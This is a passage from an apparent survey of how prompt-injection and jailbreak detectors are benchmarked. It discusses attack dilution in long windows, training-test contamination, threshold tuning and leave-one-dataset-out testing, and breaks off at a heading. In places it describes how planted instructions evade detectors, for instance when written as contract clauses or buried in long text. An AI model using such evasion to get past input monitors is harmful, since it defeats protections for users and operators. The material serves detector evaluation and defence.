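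Pairing each altered contract with its clean version matters because the highest-scoring window may not contain the attack. If a harmless window scores 0.98 and the window with the attack scores 0.90, the maximum stays at 0.98. For ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores on one collection and 98% on the other, while the choice of inserted text accounted for almost none. An ordinary AUROC, which compares altered contracts with unrelated clean ones, would mostly reflect differences between contracts. Pairing also removes most of the length confound, since the two versions differ by only a short passage.

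A detector could still react to the fact that text was inserted, rather than to the attack in it. Adding text shifts the boundaries of the windows after it, and an added paragraph can stand out from its surroundings. Heimann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two harmless insertions, an ordinary clause about sending notices and an instruction asking AI reviewers to state the contract's effective date. Horizon Labs has the highest AUROC for attacks on the private contracts, 0.898, but it also reaches 0.833 for the harmless insertions. PIGuard's AUROC for attacks is lower, at 0.700, but its 0.533 for harmless insertions is close to chance.

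However, the control combines two different tests. A detector that reacts to the notices clause is responding to the edit, but one that reacts to the harmless instruction may be responding to text addressed to an AI. Claude Opus 4.8, which Heimann and colleagues prompted as a judge, separated every attack from its original and still had control values of 0.642 and 0.692. It did not flag the harmless instruction as an attack, so a higher score does not necessarily cause a false alarm. Reporting the two insertions separately would make the control easier to interpret.

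The rankings also depend on the attacks. When Heimann and colleagues changed the topic of the inserted instructions from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUROC rose from 0.369 to 0.765 and Deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### Attacks lost inside a window

Splitting ensures that the detector processes every part of an input, but a 512-token window can still hold far more harmless text than attack. To measure this dilution, Heimann and colleagues scored each attack alone and then inside the contracts. Four of the attacks were written like typical prompt injections. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of these on their own, but only 2% of the cases where those three were inside contracts. PIGuard flagged all four on their own and 54% of the cases where they were inside contracts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged two on their own and 90% of the cases where those two were inside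 contracts. Each detector's percentage excludes contracts that it flagged without the attack.

PIGuard flagged only one of the five attacks written as contract clauses when given each attack alone, and ProtectAI v1 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none. Dilution therefore doesn't explain these misses, and smaller windows can't fix them.

Smaller windows help when dilution causes missed attacks, but there are more of them, and each can raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off on the four kinds of long document in *LongPIBench*. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced missed attacks and substantially increased false alarms, while larger ones did the reverse. No segment size gave any detector a good balance. Cutting text into non-overlapping segments can also split an attack across two of them. Overlapping windows prevent this for any attack no longer than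 the overlap, but add still more windows.

*LongPIBench*'s main results cover nine detectors and use 100 synthetic documents per task. The two kinds of error can occur at very different rates, as the results for these four detectors show.

| Detector | FPR across the four tasks | Attacks missed across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
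| DeBERTa-based detector from ProtectAI | 0% | 100% |

The detectors at the top and bottom of the table label every document the same way, so they do not distinguish attacks from benign documents. Tests on real documents showed the same pattern. Prompt Guard 2's high false-positive rate contrasts with the 1.0% or less that Heimann and colleagues measured on contracts. The two studies used different documents and prepared them differently, so neither figure is a general rate for long text.

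Large language models can read a long input without splitting it, but they too overlook harmful passages. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick out toxic, offensive or hateful sentences from numbered lists. This task differs from detecting jailbreaks, but it let them vary one property at a time. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list.

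When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. Precision also fell, but that is weaker evidence of dilution because precision tends to fall whenever harmful sentences become rarer. As the harmful share of a list rose, the models found more of the harmful sentences, but they best balanced accuracy on harmful and harmless sentences when that share was about 25%. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end. The lists were random collections of sentences, so these effects may be larger or smaller in coherent text.

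Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave the models one sentence at a time, in effect the smallest sensible window. Llama 3 found 98.4% of the toxic sentences in a set of Wikipedia comments but, judging from its precision and flag rate, also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If an evaluator flagged every text that contained a flagged sentence, and the model's errors were independent across sentences, the evaluator would wrongly flag about 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts.

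## How does test material get into a detector's training data, and what does it do to the score?

Copies and close variants of test prompts often end up in a detector's training data, because jailbreak datasets reuse each other's prompts and developers train on many of the public ones. Prompt length, truncation and windows can distort a benchmark score even without this overlap. How much the overlap raises a score depends on whether the training and test sets share exact text, a template, or only a similar kind of input.

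### Copies, near-duplicates and shared templates

The most direct form of contamination is a prompt that appears word for word in both the training and test sets. This can happen when a developer and an evaluator download the same public dataset. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists jackhhao/jailbreak-classification, a public set of labelled jailbreaks and benign prompts, among the training data for the detector ProtectAI v2. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) lists the same dataset in both the training data and the evaluation mix for the detector it studies. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors from Protect AI and Meta partly on a jailbreak-classification set, but describes it as "near in-distribution", a caution against treating the result as performance on new data.

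A near-duplicate differs from another prompt by only a few words or characters, for instance because someone edited a popular jailbreak before reposting it. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) looks for near-duplicates among the 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks used to train and test its detector. Goehausen and Sousa cut each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair of prompts, which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number that occur in either. They keep prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more on the same side of the train-test split. Comparing the resulting score with that from an ordinary random split shows how much the near-duplicates contributed. They note that this method can miss heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded versions.

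Another of their checks can't detect contamination. They shuffle the test labels, score the detector's existing predictions against the shuffled labels, and take an AUROC of 0.51 as evidence that the detector isn't recognising individual prompts. But the shuffled labels are unrelated to the predictions, so even a detector that had memorised the whole test set would score about 0.5.

Two prompts can also share a template but contain different requests, or contain the same request in different templates. Splitting the rows at random then puts related prompts in both the training and test sets. *NeuroArmor* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, has 8,456 jailbreak rows in its training data but only 1,725 distinct entries after repeated text is removed, or about one for every five rows. Suppose that every request appears in five rows, and that an evaluator assigns 70% of rows to training at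 random. For any prompt in the test set, the chance that the other four rows with the same request are all in the test set too is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Nearly every test prompt therefore shares its request with a training prompt, even though no row is in both sets. *NeuroArmor* reports an overlap check for its own row-level split but does not claim to have ruled out all overlap in meaning.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much related examples in the training and test sets can raise a score, though not for jailbreak detection. The detector examines a record of the tools an AI agent called and judges whether an attacker interfered. The main dataset has 4,402 records but only 80 tasks, so a random split puts records from the same tasks in both training and testing. Zavrak compared this with a split that puts all of a task's records in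 either training or testing.

| What the detector receives | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata such as tool names and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the calls and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes the difference to memorised tasks, though part of it may be because the new tasks are harder. The test set has only about 16 tasks. Separating the tasks also leaves another confound. Eight language models produced the benign records but only one produced the attacked records, so a detector could still use patterns specific to that model's output. *DriftNet* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection in agent records, also keeps task templates separate, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task.

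For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to keep all versions of a template on one side of the split. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to separate jailbreak templates from the requests inside them. This worked in 95% of cases when tested on known templates paired with known requests, so an evaluator could extract templates this way and compare them across datasets. Ordinary duplicate filters may miss shared templates, because two prompts from one template can pass if the inserted text is different enough. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, removes exact copies and near-duplicates, but some of its attacks and 1,831 of its benign prompts come from templates.

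Repetition within a test set causes a related problem. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one released attack set, SAA, all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so a detector that recognised the request could catch the whole set. They therefore built a version with 850 different requests in the same template, and tested those requests without the suffixes too. They also tested MTK, a detector that compares new prompts with stored benign examples, and removed those examples from the Dolly test prompts. The stored examples are effectively training data, even though they aren't used to adjust a model's weights.

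### When two datasets come from one collection

Copies are harder to notice when the datasets have different names. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* trains classifiers on jackhhao/jailbreak-classification, then tests a defence based on them with 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. The training and test jailbreaks both come from Shen and colleagues' collection. The paper gives this shared source as a reason for choosing the test prompts, saying it makes the two evaluations consistent. It calls the test prompts distinct from the training data but doesn't report a search for duplicates.

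On average, a random sample from the collection has the same share of jailbreaks that are also in the training dataset as the whole collection does. If the training dataset contains half of the collection's jailbreaks, about 50 of the 100 test jailbreaks would be copies. Removing exact matches would still leave near-copies, since many jailbreaks in the collection are variants of one another.

This doubt applies to the defence, not to the paper's detection scores for individual layers, which come from the classification dataset. The defence estimates the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak at each layer of a language model, and bypasses layers where it exceeds 0.7. It stopped 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of the 100 benign prompts. If the defence's classifiers give higher probabilities to jailbreaks from their training data, the defence bypasses more layers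 for those prompts, and the 78% rate may overestimate how many new jailbreaks it would stop.

Evaluators have to trace datasets back to their origins. Someone who tests ProtectAI v2 on Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks may be testing it on part of its training data, but the model card's list of datasets does not include the original collection's name.

Shared prompts can lower the score if their labels conflict. Goehausen and Sousa also search for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels. A detector that learned such a prompt's label from one dataset would lose points for repeating it on another.

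### Searching for shared text and shared meaning

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) audited public datasets before using them to train and test a probe. The paper calls its task prompt-injection detection, but several of its attack datasets consist of plain harmful requests. The audit treats one dataset as test data, pools all the others with the same label as training data, and then calculates two rates.

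One rate is the share of test prompts that share a 13-gram (13 consecutive words) with the training pool. The other is the share that Narendra counts as duplicates using MPNet, an embedding model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. A test prompt counts as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any training prompt is at least 0.85. A dataset passes if both rates are at most 5%.

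Narendra started with over 30 datasets and kept 14, ten of attacks and four of benign prompts. Among these, the highest 13-gram rate was 0.07% and the highest duplicate rate was 0.87%, both far below the limit. AdvBench failed with a duplicate rate of about 15%, and HarmBench failed with about 10%. Few AdvBench prompts share a 13-gram with other datasets, so searching only for copied text would not have excluded it. Three benign sources exceeded the 13-gram limit because they contain repeated instruction templates. Narendra also excluded WildJailbreak as "borderline", although its duplicate rate of about 3.5% was within the stated limit.

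A 13-gram search can't match a prompt of fewer than 13 words, and it misses a longer one if every 13-word run has a changed word. The harmful requests in JailbreakBench average 86 characters, or roughly 14 words, so a typical one contains only two 13-grams. A long jailbreak counts as overlapping if it shares one sentence with the training data, even if the rest is new.

Changes in formatting can also hide copied text. Liu first tried to label injected tool outputs by searching for the attack text. The search missed every output containing one particular multi-line attack, because AgentDojo had wrapped the attack's lines differently.

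Embedding similarity can find paraphrases, but it gives a single value for the whole prompt. Two prompts that contain the same request in long, unrelated templates may score below 0.85 because most of their text differs. If the embedding model truncates its input, it may not process the request. Two people can also write very similar requests independently, so a high cosine similarity doesn't prove that one dataset's prompt was copied from the other, but it does show that the test prompt isn't very new to the detector.

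The audit compares only datasets with the same label, so it misses prompts that one dataset labels as attacks and another as benign. It also doesn't cover the training data of the four guard models, the language models whose activations the probe uses. Narendra notes that WildGuard's developers fine-tuned it on closely related data to detect harmful requests. On direct attacks, WildGuard was the only guard model to outperform the probe built on it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 against the probe's 0.77.

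Pretraining data, the large text collections on which developers first train a language model, are even harder to audit. Goehausen and Sousa think public injection datasets such as BIPIA are almost certainly in the pretraining data of detectors built on modern language models. Dates can sometimes rule this out. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the judges Liu tested, has training data ending in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, so memorised AgentDojo prompts can't explain how it caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% FPR.

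### How much can copies add?

The share of copied prompts limits how much they can directly raise a detection rate. At a fixed threshold, the increase is c, the share of test attacks with copies in the training data, times the difference in TPR between those attacks and new ones. A detector can't catch more than 100% of the copied attacks, so the increase is at most c × [1 − TPR (new attacks)]. If a detector catches 60% of new attacks, copies can add at most 2 percentage points at Narendra's 5% limit and at most 6 at AdvBench's 15%.

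Benign test prompts that also appear in the training data can lower the measured false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose 31% of the benign test prompts are copies and the detector never flags them. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the full benign set then gives 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, on the new prompts. This calculation leaves out what the detector learned from the copies about similar prompts, and that effect can be much larger.

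### A detector trained on its benchmark's inputs

Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

For the two agent benchmarks, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it changed. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu inserted instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into τ-bench's product names. The table is sorted by the result on AgentDojo.

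| Detector | AgentDojo, TPR at 1% FPR | τ-bench, TPR at 1% FPR | BIPIA, TPR at 1% FPR | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
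| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant-L | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 78.5% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
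| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ is 0.01, so a detector's rank on BIPIA is almost useless for predicting its rank on AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks, τ is only 0.28 for detection, though it is 0.67 for false-positive rates.

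PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. Liu searched the data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from BIPIA's training half. Liu found none of the attacks from the test half.

The 95.1% in the table uses only the test half, so exact copies of attacks can't explain it. Adding the training half raises the rate only to 97.9%. Liu attributes the small difference to both halves coming from the same generator and going into the same kinds of documents. Keeping the attack strings separate therefore didn't make the test new to PIGuard.

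Results for one type of attack support this explanation. Some BIPIA attacks ask for a harmless task unrelated to what the user wanted. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

Some of the surrounding documents also overlap. Liu found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code contexts in PIGuard's training data. This overlap may have reduced false alarms on BIPIA, but by the calculation above, its direct effect is probably small.

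PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo is low mainly because of false alarms. At its default threshold, it flags 73.1% of the injected outputs but also 20.0% of the harmless ones. It gives the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirms a password update. Keeping the FPR at 1% therefore requires a threshold so high that almost no injections exceed it. By contrast, PIGuard flags only 0.2% of the harmless inputs on BIPIA at its default threshold.

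### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar inputs

Liu also compared PIGuard's performance on attacks from its training data with its performance on new ones. The training data contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, each with a generic task sentence. In the τ-bench test, the same instructions appear inside product names in tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one.

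PIGuard missed nearly half of the outputs whose attack text was in its training data, so having that text in training was not enough for reliable detection. But the comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit, because only nine attacks were new. Each attack appears in several outputs, and PIGuard may tend to catch all of them or none, which would give the 55.8% a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

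Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained on tool outputs and documents with planted instructions. Liu searched the five public training datasets of this kind for exact copies of BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates and InjecAgent instructions, and found none. Horizon-Labs still leads on both agent benchmarks. This suggests that a detector can do well without training on the benchmark's text, although the search could only detect exact copies.

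Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. PIGuard's results fit this well, but the comparison between detectors is weaker evidence because they also differ in their underlying models and context lengths. Some results don't fit neatly. The model cards of Prismor and Prompt Guard 2 mention no agent data, yet both do well on AgentDojo. Sheltron's card does mention such data, but Sheltron catches only 20.1% there. Liu suggests that Prismor does well because AgentDojo's attacks are explicit instructions to the model, like the direct injections in its training data. Training the same model twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs, would be a better test.

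Text searches are poor at detecting when datasets share a type of attack. In Narendra's audit, BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo showed no overlap with one another, even at a cosine similarity threshold as low as 0.70. Yet all three contain instructions planted in material that a model reads while doing a task. An evaluator also needs to know what kinds of input the detector trained on and how its developers produced them.

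### Memorisation or a different task?

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop for ProtectAI v2. The detector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 1.000 on 50 prompts generated by a language model and 0.000 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation, because the generated prompts overlap with public data while JailbreakBench is newer than the detector.

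The evidence for memorisation is weak. Neves and colleagues did not search the detector's training data for the 50 prompts. They describe a possible overlap because the language model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. A perfect score on 50 prompts isn't remarkable, since a detector with a 2% error rate would get all 50 right 36% of the time.

The two tests also measure different tasks. The generated set contains injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench's requests are plain text, half harmful and half benign, with no jailbreak or injection around them. Protect AI built the detector for prompt injections and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, which is reasonable for an injection detector given no injections. Fomin also found that Protect AI's detector flagged 0% of harmful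 requests.

Other systems' results in the same test also suggest that the task affected the scores. A classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks caught only 8% of the harmful requests, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that can judge a request's content, caught 91%. The difference in task is enough to explain ProtectAI v2's score of zero. The detector may still have memorised some of its training data, but to test for that, an evaluator would need new injections similar to those it was trained on.

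The F1 of 0.000 also overstates the collapse. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best value over all thresholds, but flagging all 200 requests would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must therefore come from a fixed threshold or a limited range of thresholds. The detector's AUROC of 0.600 was poor but above chance. Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.654 on JailbreakBench by counting characters.

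Protect AI's own tests are better evidence of how the detector handles unfamiliar data, because they keep the task the same. Accuracy was 99.93% on the evaluation data used during training and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used for training. Recall barely changed (99.94% to 99.74%), but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%. These figures imply that the FPR rose from about 0.1% to about 9%, so the main problem with unfamiliar data was false alarms, as with PIGuard on AgentDojo.

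### Choosing the threshold on the test prompts

Test prompts can also affect a score without entering the training data, if the evaluator uses them to choose the threshold. Neves and colleagues' detector, GuardNet, had an F1 of about 0.77 on the 50 generated prompts at the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold to 0.65 on the same prompts raised the F1 to 0.92 without any change to the detector. On JailbreakBench, the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.714, slightly above the 0.667 for flagging everything. At that threshold, GuardNet flagged 85% of the harmful requests and 53% of the benign ones. Neves and colleagues warn that tuning on the final test set makes results too optimistic.

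Goehausen and Sousa call this practice "double-dipping." Their detector's F1 on 125 BIPIA prompts was 80.2% with one threshold for all datasets, and 91.9% with a threshold chosen on those same 125 prompts to produce no false alarms. Some of this gain might carry over to new BIPIA prompts, since the detector's scores may be lower on BIPIA than on other datasets. Choosing the threshold on half of the prompts and testing on the other half would show how much.

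For thresholds that fix the false-positive rate, the expected bias is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly k of n benign test prompts score above it, which puts it at the next-highest benign score. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it if it takes one of the top k + 1. The expected FPR on new prompts is therefore

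(k + 1)/(n + 1).

WildJailbreak's evaluation split has 210 benign prompts, so with two false alarms, the expected FPR on new prompts is 3/211, or 1.4%. With 10,000 benign prompts and 100 false alarms, it would be 101/10,001, or 1.01%, and the bias would almost disappear.

Repeated prompts make a benign set smaller than it looks. Liu's AgentDojo test has 585 harmless outputs, but the published counts imply that these are 195 outputs repeated for each of three attack templates. A 1% limit on false alarms allows five, and since each output appears three times, the detector can flag only one distinct output. The result can change a lot with the scores of one or two harmless outputs. Liu gives a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% for the Llama judge's 55.3% on AgentDojo and attributes its width to a few harmless outputs with high scores.

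## How far do scores fall when whole datasets, attack types or periods are held out?

A random split is an unfair test even after every copied prompt is removed from the training data. It puts part of each source dataset in training and the rest in testing, so the test prompts share the formatting, topics and writing style of the training prompts. Holding out a whole dataset, attack type or period removes those similarities. The detection rate then falls by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly its full value, depending on how much the held-out prompts differ from the training prompts.

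### Inflation without a single duplicate

If a detector learns to treat Enron's email format as a sign that a prompt is harmless, it will correctly classify the Enron emails in a randomly split test set. But it will also miss attacks in emails with the same format.

Fomin's collection shows how high a score this kind of learning could produce. A classifier that could recognise only which of the 17 datasets a prompt comes from could score each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. Every AdvBench prompt would get 1, every Enron email would get 0, and every prompt from Qualifire, where 40% are malicious, would get 0.4. Using the dataset sizes that Fomin lists, this classifier would have an AUROC of about 0.97, and an accuracy of about 90% if it flagged every prompt that scored above 0.5. It would reach these scores without any duplicate prompts, but it would be useless on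 a dataset that was not in its training data.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes this advantage. Researchers who study how models cope with new kinds of data already used the same procedure with other units, such as hospitals or camera locations. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, applied it to datasets of malicious prompts. It has four steps:

1. Collect K datasets, and merge any that are really one, as Fomin did with Gandalf and Mosscap.
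2. Set one dataset aside and train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.

If D is the full collection and Dᵢ is the dataset set aside, the result for that dataset is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only one class, so AUROC, which requires both, can't be calculated for them individually. For individual datasets, Fomin reports accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which equals the TPR in an all-malicious dataset and 1 − FPR in an all-benign one. For the overall result, he pools the scores of all the held-out prompts and calculates one AUROC.

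The pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one tends to score higher than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so these scoring differences probably account for part of the drop. They don't account for all of it, because the ranking was also poor within some datasets. Among the six that contain both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

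### The gap on 18 datasets

Fomin's 18 datasets (about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious) contain jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, so the results cover more than jailbreaks.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each in turn. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the test sets that six of the datasets provide, and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The share of attack–benign pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% under LODO. The gap was similar or larger for three other models.

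| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation scores are almost the same for all four models, even though probes on the two Qwen models transfer much worse. Cross-validation also ranks Llama last, although it is second under LODO. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had a LODO AUROC of 0.910, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

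For the six datasets with their own test sets, Fomin compares accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in the training data.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
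| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The probe's false-positive rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when it had never trained on them. On Mosscap, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap could easily be chance.

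These gaps also appear in datasets that contain both classes. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets, all but BIPIA. He also reports an average of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which does not fit his other results. BIPIA's held-out accuracy is 63.1%, so its gap can't exceed 37 points, and an average weighted by dataset size should be at most about 21.

Results for individual datasets vary widely around the average for all 17. Accuracy on the benign datasets Dolly and OpenOrca stayed at 99.6% and 98.0% when Fomin held them out, which pulls the overall gap down. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, it caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. An operator therefore can't predict how a detector will do on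 new data by subtracting the 8.4-point gap from its published score.

LODO also requires retraining the detector, which evaluators can rarely do with a released one. In Fomin's comparison at a 0.4% FPR, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and his probe caught 20.4%. The probe had never trained on the dataset it was tested on, but Fomin could not hold datasets out of Prompt Guard 2's training. Prompt Guard 2's lead may therefore come partly from training on the same or similar prompts.

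### Searching for the shortcuts

Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time with one representation of the activations and 89.1% with the raw activations of the final layer, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A detector could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut. But the classifier could also be relying on real differences between the attacks, since an attempt to extract a password doesn't look like a request for bomb-making instructions.

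The 96.6% result used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, which would make a detector easier to inspect. Fomin's next measure, coefficient retention, identifies features whose importance to the detector depends on a single dataset. For feature j, it is

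rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's coefficient in a detector trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient when dataset i is left out. If a coefficient is 2.0 with all the datasets and falls to 0.06 without one of them, r is 0.03. One of the features in Fomin's detector lost that much when he removed Jayavibhav.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if r is 0.5 or less. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off; on Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple comparison of the two classes.

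But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to attacks. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection, so a feature that correctly indicated such attempts would lose most of its value to the detector without Mosscap, and its coefficient would probably fall. Six of Fomin's shortcut features depended on Mosscap, and some of them may be valid signs of password extraction.

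Removing the 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin explains that other features make up for the missing ones, and he rightly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features can't show whether the detector uses dataset identity through many weak features or the gap has another cause.

### Seven fixes and a duplicate search

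Fomin also tried seven methods that might help a detector ignore dataset identity. The resulting changes were small compared with the 8.4-point AUROC gap, though they appear to be measured in accuracy.

| Method | Model | Change under LODO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the detector so that its features don't reveal the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |
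| Weighting prompts by 1/(dataset size) | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

Reweighting unsurprisingly fails, since it changes how much each dataset counts but cannot add an attack to Enron or a benign prompt to AdvBench. A prompt's label can therefore still be inferred from its dataset.

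The 1.75-point loss in the second row comes from the particular directions removed, since removing 16 random directions from the activations changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Removing those particular directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack. If so, removing all traces of the dataset will also remove some of what the detector needs.

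Fomin expects that removing duplicate prompts would widen the gap, and this seems right. He searched for prompts that occur in more than one dataset and found that 10.5% were exact duplicates, all of them benign prompts shared between all-benign datasets. When he holds out one of these datasets, copies of its prompts remain in the training data, which makes the LODO score too high.

The search did not count related prompts within a dataset. BIPIA inserts the same attacks into many documents, and five-fold cross-validation spreads the resulting prompts across training and test sets. Some of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from shared attack texts, just as repeated requests and templates inflate scores on other random splits. Rerunning cross-validation with all versions of an attack in the same fold would show how much. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of dataset shortcuts.

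### Holding out a type of attack

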